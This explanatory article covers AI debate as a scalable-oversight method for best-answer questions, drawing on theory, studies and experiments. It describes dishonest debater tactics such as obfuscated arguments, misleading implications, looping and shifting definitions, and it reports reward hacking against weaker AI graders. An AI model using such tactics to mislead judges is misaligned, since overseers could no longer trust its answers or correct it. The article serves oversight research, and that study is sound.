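# AI Debate on Questions That Ask for the Best Answer

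## How debate works and what a best-answer question asks

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors could not reliably answer alone. Two AI systems argue, either for rival answers or for and against a single answer, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate as a training method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). The winning system receives a reward, so over many debates training strengthens whatever behaviour tends to win, which the three researchers hoped would be honest argument.

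Debate is part of scalable oversight, a field that looks for ways to supervise AI systems on work that people cannot check directly. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes the problem as whether an overseer can evaluate and steer a more capable system while using far fewer resources. Much of the difficulty comes from the effort that checking takes. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that people could eventually understand most single actions of an AI system if they investigated for long enough, but that AI systems will take far too many actions for people to investigate each one this way.

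People often ask AI systems for the best plan, design, or move in a game. A debater can offer a good answer and describe it accurately, yet be wrong to call it the best because a better one exists that nobody has found. It is harder to determine whether debate can handle this kind of error than whether it can catch a lie.

### Why people cannot simply rate the answers

The usual way to train a model on tasks with no automatic check is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training pushes the first model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. The method has worked well where raters can tell good outputs from bad, but Michael, Mahdi and colleagues pointed out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that when raters can't, it trains models to sound truthful whether or not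 they are.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that writes legal contracts of several thousand pages. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify even one, and training requires a great many ratings. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds the historical case of Robert Moses, who never held elected office but drafted New York state laws in which a few well-placed phrases gave him enormous power. The legislators who sponsored and passed these laws did not know how much power they were giving him. Research is no easier to rate. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, consider an AI agent that carries out a whole project in quantitative social science. The agent has to make many small decisions, each with several plausible options, and follow rules that nobody thought to write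 into the instructions. For example, it should not compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and then report the most surprising one, but the finished paper might not show that it had done so.

*EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos and asked experts to verify the assessments. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct outputs. They had some sense of which outputs were wrong, since a planted error drew lower agreement than a correct output 77% of the time. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) suggests one reason experts miss errors. Its evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, which can hide factual mistakes.

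Training on such ratings makes this worse, because it favours the errors that reviewers overlook. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that if a model learns to win approval for the research it writes, its remaining mistakes will cluster among those that people are least likely to catch. In the *Machine Bullshit* (2025) experiments, reinforcement learning from human feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect score from the evaluator to more than 80%. On one test set, it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements).

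AI graders have the same weakness. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on math problems with a weaker model as the only source of reward. The reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

Debate gives the judge a smaller job. In the contract example, a second AI system looks for a flaw and points to a few lines, so the judge only has to read those lines and decide whether the flaw is real.

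### One debate from question to reward

The simplest version of the game, as Irving and colleagues set it out, has five rules:

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

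The judge also needs to be told what counts as winning. Under the rule suggested in the 2018 paper, the winner is "the agent who said the most useful true thing."

One example is the question "Where should I go on vacation?" One debater, Alice, answers Alaska. This answer is hard to fault on its own because the person asking cannot tell whether somewhere better exists. Bob, the other debater, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, and Bob would win if the debate stopped here. Alice replies that the traveller can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time. The judge had not thought of the passport, so Alaska is now ahead. Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks, which puts Bali ahead again. The debate continues until one debater no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind, and resigns.

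Feeling certain is no reason for the judge to stop early. After the opening answers, the judge might have felt sure of Bali, having forgotten about passports. After Alice's reply, the judge might have felt just as sure of Alaska, not knowing about the expedited service.

The debaters in this debate follow one line of argument through a very large tree of possible arguments, so they don't list everything that bears on the choice, such as Bali's beaches or Alaska's pleasant summers. One line is enough if both debaters are strong, because each will have picked its best reply, and the outcome is then evidence about the whole tree. Irving and colleagues compare this to watching one game of Go between two professionals. An amateur who can't assess the individual moves can still count the score at the end and get a fair idea of who is the better player.

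A debater that changes its answer loses. Suppose that Alice, instead of raising the passport, had said "Wait, no...Hawaii!" Bob should then win, because Alice has given up Alaska and Bali was a sufficient reply to it. Yet Hawaii may well be the better holiday, because it is both warm and inside the United States. The rule makes sense for the fully trained debaters that Irving and colleagues have in mind, since an Alice who could find the best destination would have opened with it. The rule is much harder to justify for debaters with limited time to search. If Alice thinks of Hawaii only halfway through, the judge decides that Bali beats Alaska but doesn't learn whether Hawaii beats both.

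Alice can also honestly argue that nobody can answer the question with confidence because Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. The judge should reward this argument only if Alice can defend it. Bob can defeat the argument by naming an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets.

The judge's verdict then becomes the reward used to train the debaters. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, one debater writes a solution to a mathematics problem and the other writes a critique. In a longer version, the first debater adds a rebuttal. The judge, a weaker model, votes eight times. If six votes go to the first debater, it receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. A single model plays both parts under different instructions and learns from both. After training, a user can take the opening answer without running the debate.

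The critic in that experiment offers no answer of its own. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a similar format, in which the critic may agree or disagree with a proposed solution. This format suits mathematics and programming, where a solution is right or wrong. It suits the holiday question less well, because a critic can list Alaska's faults without showing that anywhere else is better.

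Researchers measure what the opponent adds by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge questions it. Michael and colleagues, who introduced the comparison, assigned their consultant the wrong answer half the time. They wanted to imitate the worst case of training on human ratings, a persuasive expert whom the judge has no reason to trust. Elasky and colleagues prefer a milder form, open consultancy, in which the consultant defends its own answer. They worry that forcing a model to argue for something it would never have said makes consultancy look weaker than it is, and debate stronger by comparison.

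### What it takes for an answer to be best

A best-answer question asks for the best item among many candidates. To say that answer a is best is to say that no candidate b beats it. In symbols, with A for the set of candidates and b ≻ a for "b is better than a", the claim is

∀b ∈ A: not (b ≻ a).

A single b in A with b ≻ a refutes the claim that a is best, but confirming the claim may require comparing a with every other candidate. The definition allows more than one best answer, either because answers tie or because they can't be compared. Alaska and Bali would both be best answers to the holiday question if they really were too different to compare. The definition also presupposes an agreed sense of "better". For a route, this may mean shorter, while for a holiday it depends on what the person asking cares about, which the debaters may also have to argue about.

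Factual questions differ from questions that ask for the best answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had debaters defend pairs of statements, one true and one false. One pair concerned whether United States policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. Evidence for one statement counts against the other, and the judge need not consider a third that nobody has mentioned. Puzzles such as sudoku differ from both kinds of question. However long a grid took to fill, anyone can check its rows, columns and boxes in a minute or two, and if they are correct, there is no need to look for another answer.

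Showing that a route is the shortest possible is much harder than finding a short one. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998* project sought the quickest walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea. According to the project's own account, *korea81998 Computation*, Keld Helsgaun, a specialist in finding good tours, received the data on 10 December 2024 and within an hour had a tour of 15,399,990 seconds, about 178 days. The next day he had one of 15,386,177 seconds. Anyone with the table of walking times can check either figure by addition. The first tour's stated length was correct, but the tour was nearly four hours longer than necessary. Showing that no tour is shorter than the second was the main task in a computation that lasted three months and used roughly 44 years of processor time.

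Comparing tours one at a time would have been hopeless, so in that proof the mathematicians calculated a lower bound on the length of any tour and raised it until it equaled the length of the tour they already had. For a contract or a holiday, we can seldom calculate a similar limit on how good the alternatives could be.

For some well-defined problems, nobody has proved a bound that shows the best known answer can't be beaten. The kissing number of a space is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Isaac Newton and David Gregory discussed in 1694 whether the answer in three dimensions was 12 or 13, and that the proof that it is 12 came more than two centuries later. Mathematicians know the exact number for only six choices of dimension,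 and eleven is not one of them. The record in eleven dimensions was 592 until AlphaEvolve, an AI coding agent, found an arrangement of 593 spheres (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). A group of AI agents that could inspect and extend one another's work then reached 604. All of these arrangements are valid, but nobody yet knows whether 604 is the best possible.

An answer to a best-answer question can therefore fail in three ways, and the opponent has to respond differently to each. The answer may be false. If a debater presents an arrangement of 605 spheres and two of them overlap, the opponent wins by pointing out the pair. The answer may be true but not the best, like the arrangement of 593. It contains no mistake to point out, so the opponent has to find a larger arrangement. Or the support for the answer may be too tangled to check. For example, a debater might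 defend a research plan with thousands of small estimates, a few of them wrong. The opponent may be sure that the total is off without knowing which estimates are wrong. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

Debate is designed to catch lies, which makes the arrangement of 593 a difficult case. A debater who calls it "the best I have found" is telling the truth, even if the debater suspects that another week of searching would turn up a better one.

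### Compute budgets and four views of the problem

Whether a debater finds that better answer depends partly on its compute budget, the amount of computation it may use to search for answers and prepare arguments. A model can use the budget to reason for longer before it speaks. It can try many candidates and keep or combine the good ones, as Helsgaun did when he merged 47 tours to get his record. It can also run more agents at once, as in the search that reached 604 spheres. But a debater can use the same computation to persuade, for instance by drafting twenty versions of an argument and choosing the one most likely to impress the judge.

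Irving and colleagues wanted debaters of roughly equal strength, and warned that a debater who is too strong may be able to lie in ways the other cannot refute. Their remedy was to have one trained model play both sides. That equalises ability, but two copies of a model are still unequal if one has ten times as long to search.

The most hopeful view of how debate handles best-answer questions goes back to Irving and colleagues. It holds that rival answers expose each other's faults, so a debater who opens with anything but the best answer will lose to one who names a better one. A more pessimistic view is that some bad arguments take too much work to refute. *Debate update* supports this view by showing that both debaters can know a conclusion is flawed while neither knows where the flaw lies. One proposal, a budget swap, is to run the same dispute twice, giving the larger compute budget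 to a different debater each time, and see whether the verdict changes. Li and colleagues would instead disallow fragile arguments, so that a debater loses if small errors in its subclaims, the smaller claims that support its main claim, could too easily overturn the conclusion.

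## The view that rival answers expose each other's faults

Irving and colleagues based their case for debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything the judge might check, while an opponent only needs to find one inconsistency. If the claim holds, a debater facing a capable opponent does best by telling the truth. Training can then reward honest answers even though the people running it don't know which answers are right.

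Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras illustrate the claim in slides for their paper *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). One debater boasts that it can reverse the "one-way" function that Bitcoin relies on, using a method with an impressive made-up name. The opponent replies that the method fails 5% of the time and would have to succeed thousands of times in a row. The first debater insists that it never fails, and a judge who knows no cryptography can't yet tell who is right. The opponent then supplies a file of inputs and predicts that the first debater's program will either take more than an hour or get at least one of them wrong. The first debater hands over code that doesn't work, and the opponent wins.

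Irving and colleagues acknowledged that whether lying is harder depends on the setting, and they ran one small test with pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole picture. Each named a digit, and they took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, a neural network that saw nothing else. The judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six pixels chosen at random. When an honest program and a lying one chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The liar had to commit to one false digit at the start. Without that rule, the honest program's win rate with six pixels fell to 74.4%. The experimenters gave the honest program the right digit, so the test measured how well it could defend a correct answer, not how well it could find one.

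### How a weak judge can settle a hard question

Irving and colleagues also proved a theorem about what a judge can decide if both debaters play perfectly. They replaced the human judge with a program, H, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. They asked which questions H could settle with more and more help. In the formulas below, q is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

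1. With no debaters, H works out the answer alone: H(q).
2. With one debater, Alice supplies something for H to check, such as a completed sudoku grid. The answer is yes if some grid passes the check: ∃x H(q, x).
3. With two debaters, Alice supplies x and Bob replies with y. Alice can be sure of winning only if she has an x that survives every reply: ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y).
4. With more turns, Alice needs an opening such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement such that, whatever Bob replies to that, and so on: ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …).

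Each extra turn appears to let H settle harder questions. If the number of turns can also grow as a fixed power of the question's length, H can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Because memory can be reused, the class includes some enormous computations. For example, a program with room for one number and one running total could count all the primes up to a 200-bit number, though it would take impractically long.

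Counting primes shows how a debate gets around this. Suppose the question is how many primes are below 16. The right answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven. She must also say how many are below 8, and she correctly says four, which commits her to three from 8 to 15. There are only two, so Bob points to that half. Alice then says there is one prime from 8 to 11, which commits her to two from 12 to 15, and Bob points there. She says one of 12 and 13 is prime, which commits her to one of 14 and 15, and Bob points there too. Alice admits that 14 is not prime, so she must claim that 15 is. The judge divides 15 by 3 and sees that it is not prime, so Alice loses.

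If Alice had put the extra prime in a different range, Bob would have challenged her count for that range instead. Each exchange halves the range, so a dispute about the primes below a billion takes about 30 exchanges. The judge only has to add and subtract, and then test whether one number is prime. The same halving works for a long simulation. Alice states the result and the simulation's state at the halfway point, Bob says which half is wrong, and they continue until they disagree about a single step.

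The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Alice must know the count before she can defend it, and for 200-bit numbers the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps. They called the result an analogy and did not expect trained models to solve everything in PSPACE. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) doubt that AI systems will ever solve the worst cases of such problems. They think an AI system's advantage over people is more likely to come from what it has learned about the world than from raw computation.

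Lechner and colleagues also point out that a winning strategy can exist without training ever finding it. They constructed cases in which opposed debaters can't learn the right answers at all, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. They also found that a few wrong verdicts can lead to many mistakes. For any constant d above 1, there are problems on which k wrong verdicts cause the debaters to make a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. The UK AI Security Institute acknowledges a similar gap between the strategies that exist and those that training finds. Its *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists, among the things debate needs in order to work, "exploration guarantees", meaning assurance that training has tried enough alternatives.

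### Why the winning move is to name the best answer

The 2018 paper mainly compares debate to choosing the best move in a Go position, which is a best-answer question. If AlphaZero, DeepMind's Go program, proposes a move, a second copy can propose a countermove, the first copy can answer that, and so on until the game ends and the score determines the winner.

For many best-answer questions, two statements would be enough. If the judge can compare any two candidates, a debate in which Alice names a and Bob names b has the form of the third step above:

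∃a ∀b: not (b ≻ a).

Alice is safe only if she opens with an answer that Bob can't beat, which in the holiday example is the best destination. The judge makes a single comparison, whether there are ten possible destinations or a million. Irving and colleagues contrast this with amplification, a related method in which a person splits a question into subquestions for an AI system to answer. If each subquestion compares two destinations, finding the best of a million takes about 20 layers of subquestions. Debate avoids those layers because Bob has already chosen which destination to compare with Alice's.

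The judge's comparisons do have to be consistent. A judge who preferred Alaska to Bali, Bali to Hawaii and Hawaii to Alaska would let Bob win every time. When the judge can't compare two answers immediately, the debate needs more statements, as it did when Alice brought up the passport.

All of this assumes that Alice can find the best answer and that Bob can find anything better than hers. Suppose instead that they are debating the kissing number in eleven dimensions, and Alice offers the arrangement of 593 spheres. If Bob has found the arrangement of 604, he wins, and Alice's loss pushes her to search harder next time. If Bob has found nothing above 593, Alice wins. In both cases, the judge gets the better of the two answers but doesn't learn whether 605 is possible. If B is the set of candidates that Bob managed to examine, all that Alice's victory establishes is

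∀b ∈ B: not (b ≻ a).

The value of this depends on how well Bob searched. Defenders of debate can reply that training improves both searches, because Bob can exploit whatever Alice overlooks and has to get stronger to beat her as she improves. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters close to perfect play would sometimes miss arguments but not set out to mislead the judge. They admitted that this was "far from a solid argument".

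Bob may also have found the same answer as Alice. This is likely when both are copies of one model, and abramdemski (2020) points out in *How should AI debate be judged?* that it can happen early in training, long before the answers are good. The two copies then have nothing to argue about, and nobody learns that a better answer exists. Rohin Shah suggested in the same discussion that developers could discard such rounds and sample new answers. abramdemski doubted that randomness would keep the answers different for long, because if nearly every variant is worse than the shared answer, training may make the model stop varying its answers. Shah then proposed rewarding the debaters for saying different things and phasing out the reward during training, and abramdemski agreed that some version of this would probably work.

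Debate can also run into trouble if Alice always speaks first and usually names the best answer, because the judge will learn to trust whoever speaks first. abramdemski imagines a debate about the sum of a long list of numbers in which the first speaker says 92 and refuses to break the total down, because the judge already believes the answer and a breakdown would only give the opponent something to attack. One remedy is to hide from the judge who answered first, although the debaters might find ways to argue about who went first as well.

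Sometimes the honest response is to say that the question is too hard for the debate. In a game that might last more than 100 moves, Alice can say that 100 statements won't settle who wins. The debaters then play the game, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay him. If Alice hasn't lost after 100 moves, she has justified her doubt. Doubt about the spheres is harder to justify. Bob may suspect that an arrangement of 605 spheres exists, but he has no similar way to prove it without producing one.

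### Writing out the work and pointing to one wrong step

The 2018 theorem left open whether an honest debater with limited compute could win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues addressed this with doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest debater and the judge each do only a practical amount of work.

They start with a task that someone could carry out by following instructions for T steps. Some of the steps call for human judgment, such as deciding whether a study has an obvious flaw. The simplest version of the debate goes as follows:

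1. Alice writes out every step of the task with its result. Where a step calls for human judgment, she predicts what a person would say.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and to the earlier results on which it depends.
3. The judge checks that step, asking a person at most one question. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

If Alice has made no mistakes, Bob has none to point out. If her final answer is wrong, at least one step must fail to follow from the steps before it, and Bob can find that step by doing the task himself and comparing his work with hers.

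The honest debater therefore carries out the task only once. For a task of T steps, this takes about T log T operations, where the log T factor comes from keeping track of one's place. For a million steps, log T is about 20. The number of human judgments is constant, so a contract ten times as long needs no more of them. The honest debater wins even if the liar has unlimited compute, because no amount of compute can make a wrong step right once the liar has stated it.

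Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to search the literature, drop studies with clearly flawed methods, keep only randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the remaining results statistically. Alice follows them and quotes the passages behind each decision. Bob objects to one exclusion, so the judge only has to look at that study.

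People will disagree about whether some studies are flawed, so in a second version of the debate Alice predicts what share of raters will find a flaw, such as three quarters. If Bob disputes her prediction, the judge asks a group of raters, and Alice wins if the actual share is close enough to her figure. This only works if small errors in such predictions can't add up to a different conclusion. The number of human judgments grows with the square of K, which measures how sensitive the conclusion is to those errors. If an argument is very sensitive, the debate no longer reduces the number of judgments needed.

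In both versions, the researcher supplies the plan. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover the case where Alice has to think of one. She proposes a solution, perhaps a research plan with reasons for each part, and then writes out all the steps needed to check it. Bob again points to one step. The work required is nearly the same as before, not counting the time Alice spends finding her solution.

This matters a great deal for best-answer questions. If Bob names a better plan than Alice's, he can write out the comparison and the judge can verify it with little computation. But the theorem does not limit how long Bob may need to find that plan. An honest Bob with too little time may lose to an honest Alice whose plan is only fairly good, even though neither has written down a wrong step.

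The result also covers less than the 2018 theorem. Li and colleagues note that debaters with bounded compute can solve "a more limited class of problems". In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) ask whether the second debater is necessary. Computer scientists have known since the early 1990s that a single untrusted system can convince a quick judge of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, as long as the task has an exact mathematical definition. The proof fails when some steps depend on human judgment, because nobody can write out the rule that people follow, but adding an opponent avoids this problem.

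Chen and colleagues show that one system is enough if a small share of wrong human judgments wouldn't change the conclusion, because the judge can then check a random sample. They object to debate because it assumes two equally able systems, one of them truthful. Best-answer questions raise a further difficulty, since two truthful, equally able debaters can both miss the best answer.

### How little the judge has to read

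Even a judge who checks only one step must read some of a long transcript to find it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how much by counting the bits (zeros and ones) that the judge has to read from the question and the debate together.

Suppose s elementary yes-or-no operations are enough to compute the answer. Alice writes down the result of every operation. Bob either accepts her work or gives the position of an operation she got wrong. The judge reads the position, which takes log₂ s bits, and then the disputed result and its two inputs, which take one bit each. For a million operations, the judge reads about 23 bits in total.

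The judge can't do much better than this. Each bit the judge reads can lead to one of two places next, so a judge who reads ℓ bits can reach fewer than 2^ℓ places. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge must be able to reach a million places, which takes about 20 bits. Letting the judge choose places at random and be wrong up to a third of the time lowers this minimum by no more than three bits.

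The 2026 paper's main theorem is that a number of bits proportional to log n is enough for every question of length n that debate can settle efficiently, including all of PSPACE. Alice and Bob hold their usual debate, and then Alice writes out the judge's reasoning about it for Bob to challenge. The paper gives a figure of around 20 queries for a million-bit question, but the number depends on how much reasoning the judge would have had to do, and would be about 43 if that reasoning took n² operations.

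Each query reads one bit, which is much easier than deciding whether a study is flawed. The theorem also assumes, as in 2018, that the debaters have unlimited compute. It is an open question whether the judge's work stays this small when the debaters' compute is limited, or when some of the judge's queries are questions about human values. For best-answer questions, the result means the judge's time is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Even if a debater searched for months to find a better design, the judge could settle the dispute by reading a few dozen bits.

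### When two answers both survive

In many debates, nobody will find a decisive error before the debaters use up their statements. abramdemski asked what the judge should do in that case, and Christiano, one of the three researchers behind the 2018 proposal, replied in July 2020.

Christiano's rule depends on how many statements remain in the debate. When no statements are left, the judge makes a best guess from what the debaters have said. When N + 1 statements are left and neither debater challenges the other, the judge should assume that each could have used a debate of length N to defend everything it said. If one debater challenges a claim, both debaters spend the remaining statements on it.

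Suppose answers A and B conflict, and each could survive a debate of length N. Christiano said that what the judge can infer from this is "basically the open research question". The hope was that judges could draw stronger conclusions as N grew, with each length building on what they had learned from shorter debates. Christiano added that even after training, the judge would know only that neither debater expected to gain much by challenging the other. A flaw might go unchallenged because it would take too long to explain.

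Two rival research plans might both survive a debate if each debater defends its cost estimates and choice of methods, and neither makes a claim that the other can refute in 50 statements. The judge would then learn that both plans are reasonable. Another 50 statements might show which plan is better, since the debaters could go into more detail. They would do little to show whether a third plan is better than both, unless a debater used them to look for one.

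### Steps that a person can judge

Doubly-efficient debate works only if a debater can write out the whole argument in steps that a careful person with enough time could check, even though nobody has to read all of it.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers the objection that some of an AI system's reasoning may not break down into such steps. Human judgment and AI reasoning are both computations, and on a widely held view any computer can simulate any other with a slowdown no worse than a fixed power of the original running time. A version in steps that people can follow should therefore exist, but it may be far too long to write. If the slowdown squares the number of steps, a million steps of AI reasoning become a trillion. A model might also use a shortcut learned from its training data, when justifying the shortcut to a person would mean going back through much of that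 data. The debaters could expand only the part of the argument that Bob disputes, but this can fail when neither of them knows which part is wrong.

For a best-answer question, the written argument also has to rule out every other candidate. The proof for the tour of South Korean bars did this with a lower bound. Doubly-efficient debate could spare a judge from checking a computation of that size, since an opponent would only have to point to one wrong step. Without a lower bound, a debater can explain why the contract or holiday it proposes meets the request and beats each alternative it considered, but it has no calculation to support the claim that nothing better exists.

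## The view that some bad arguments cost too much to refute

An honest debater can defeat a false argument by pointing to a wrong step, but only if they can find one. In 2019 and 2020, OpenAI researchers ran debates between people and came across obfuscated arguments, whose errors neither side could find.

### Physics debates before lay judges

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the 2019 experiments, in which people stood in for AI systems. Two people who understood a physics problem argued about it in front of a judge who didn't. One honestly defended the right answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one by whatever means seemed likely to work.

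The problems came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that take careful thought but little calculation. In one of them, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the reader has to say whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice pushes aside its own weight in water and the air weighs almost nothing.)

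The researchers wanted questions with one clear answer that the debaters fully understood. A question about slinkies was a problem because videos showed what a slinky does, but nobody on the team could explain why. Other questions turned out to be underspecified when someone trying to build a dishonest argument found a reasonable case for a different answer. These requirements made the test easier than many best-answer questions would be, since people who ask for the best plan or design seldom have a known right answer to compare with the verdict.

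The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. They had first planned to measure whether debate improved on a judge's unaided guess, or on a single explanation that might be right or wrong, but they changed the goal because they wanted the honest debater to win clearly and consistently. The early debates didn't work reliably even with very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them.

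The team then repeatedly ran debates, looked for the trick that had let the dishonest side win, and changed the rules to stop it.

### Dishonest tactics and the rules that answered them

In the first debates, the two sides took turns writing free text, and the dishonest debater could avoid the point. In a debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly. To avoid answering, the dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a question of their own.

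A more attentive judge would not have solved this. As Barnes explained in a podcast interview with Filan (2021), if two physicists discuss a problem you don't understand and each says the other has made a mistake, you can't tell which alleged mistake to look into. The physicists can, because they know which mistake is real.

The new rules therefore let the debaters direct the judge's attention. In each round, both debaters support their answers with a few short claims and object to each other's claims. One disputed claim becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. Both debaters write at the same time, and each must argue for its own answer, because the team had noticed that an honest debater did worse when it could only attack the dishonest debater's breakdown of the problem.

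These rounds created openings for other tricks, which Barnes and Christiano list in *Debate update*:

- **Misleading implications.** A debater could make only true claims that together suggested something false, leaving no single claim to attack. The rules added a question to every round about which answer was better in light of the claims made so far, and the opponent could choose to debate that.
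- **Looping.** A debater could steer the debate back to the same question again and again and so avoid ever losing. Choosing the next subject now costs a small part of the debater's score. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can win the cost back by reaching it, but a dishonest one who keeps paying finds no mistake to reach.
- **Overconfidence.** Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge simply picks whoever was closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100. The rules now score debaters by the probability they gave to what turned out to be true. On a logarithmic scale, the exaggeration gains 0.02 points in each of those 98 cases and loses 5.3 points in each of the other two, so honesty pays better on average.

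### Shifting definitions and cross-examination

Ambiguous words caused more trouble. In a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so water spills over the edge of the tub.

This argument uses "the iceberg" in two senses. If it means only the ice, the ice does displace more water after the air escapes, but the air no longer displaces any, so the total need not rise. If it means the ice and the air together, the water would spill if displacement rose, but displacement doesn't rise. Whichever step the honest debater challenged, the dishonest debater could choose the meaning that made that step true. The switch was hard to explain to a judge in 250 characters, and the judge couldn't just penalise ambiguity because honest debaters also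 wrote ambiguous sentences.

The solution was cross-examination. When a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater at that moment. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant, and the copy doesn't know which step is under attack. If the copy says "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it says "the ice and the air", the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If it gives different answers when asked several times, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

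The human debaters couldn't save copies of themselves, so when an answer in cross-examination surprised the other side, they went back to the original statement, settled what it meant, and replayed the debate from there. This relied on some good faith, since a losing debater could have kept asking to go back.

### Why the judge picks the better answer

The researchers also changed the judge's task. At first, the judge decided whether the debaters' claims were true. But some claims are neither clearly true nor clearly false. The standard example is "The king of France is bald", since France has no king. Under the new rules, each debater answers a question and the judge decides which answer is better.

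The change also let debaters admit uncertainty. Barnes told Filan that an answer like "this is probably the case, but it might be that" can beat a confident one if the debater giving it shows that the confidence is unjustified.

The new question brought debate closer to best-answer questions, although the judge still compares only two candidates. It also gave debaters a reason to appeal to the judge's values. Barnes described a case from American competitive debating in which a team argued that the judges should favour its answer because doing so would make debating more fun and so benefit students. A rule could forbid such appeals, but Barnes thought it would also rule out questions about what someone should do. She concluded that debaters will end up arguing about the consequences of choosing one answer over the other.

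### How an error disappears among subclaims

The rounds described above are a form of recursive debate. Alice supports her claim with several subclaims. Bob chooses one to dispute, Alice supports it with further subclaims, and they continue until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to decide. If Alice gives three subclaims in each of ten rounds, the full argument has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, claims at its lowest level, but the debaters follow a single path down to one of them.

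The method depends on Bob choosing well. In the earlier debate about the primes below 16, he could count the primes in each half of the range. If he had known only the total, he would have had to guess.

Barnes and colleagues describe how Alice can take advantage of this. Suppose both debaters know the total for a large range, can count exactly in small ranges, and can only estimate in between. Alice claims a total that is 8 too high. She splits the range in half and sets each figure about 4 above her estimate, then about 2 above for each quarter, and so on. The excess is soon smaller than the uncertainty in Bob's own estimates, so he has to choose at random. After ten halvings, there are 1,024 small ranges, and about eight of them contain an error. Bob's chance of reaching one is less than 1%. More generally, if there are k errors and Bob guesses for d rounds, where 2^d is much larger than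 k, his chance is about

k / 2^d.

*Debate update* shows that a similar trick works in logic. Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks some statement A that is as likely to be true as false as far as anyone knows, and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Bob knows that F is false, so he knows that one of Alice's two claims is wrong. If A is false, the first claim is wrong, and if A is true, the second is wrong, because a true statement can't imply a false one. Bob can't say which claim is wrong without knowing whether A is true.

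Alice can then support each claim in the same way, using new statements that nobody is sure about. After two rounds there are four claims, exactly one of which is false, and each has a 25% chance of being the false one. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and each is 99.9% likely to be true. Bob can only tell the judge that the claim being considered is very probably true.

In a physics debate, the statements Alice chooses also have to sound like something an honest debater would say. She can do this by picking relevant subclaims that would probably be true if her answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if it were wrong. She keeps adding subclaims until she either happens to be defending something true or has enough false assumptions to support her answer.

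The researchers first ran into the difficulty without following a recipe. Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water further. She believed that without friction they must squirt equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she argued that one pipe would squirt further, using Bernoulli's principle that pressure is lower where a fluid moves faster. When she switched back to the honest side, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the flaw. She could have asked the judge to weigh the argument about perpetual motion against the one about pressure, but debate is meant to spare the judge from weighing two large arguments.

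### A number that nobody can factor

In the clearest example of an obfuscated argument, N is the product of two secret primes, p and q, each a little over 300 digits long. Alice says that N is prime, and Bob correctly disagrees.

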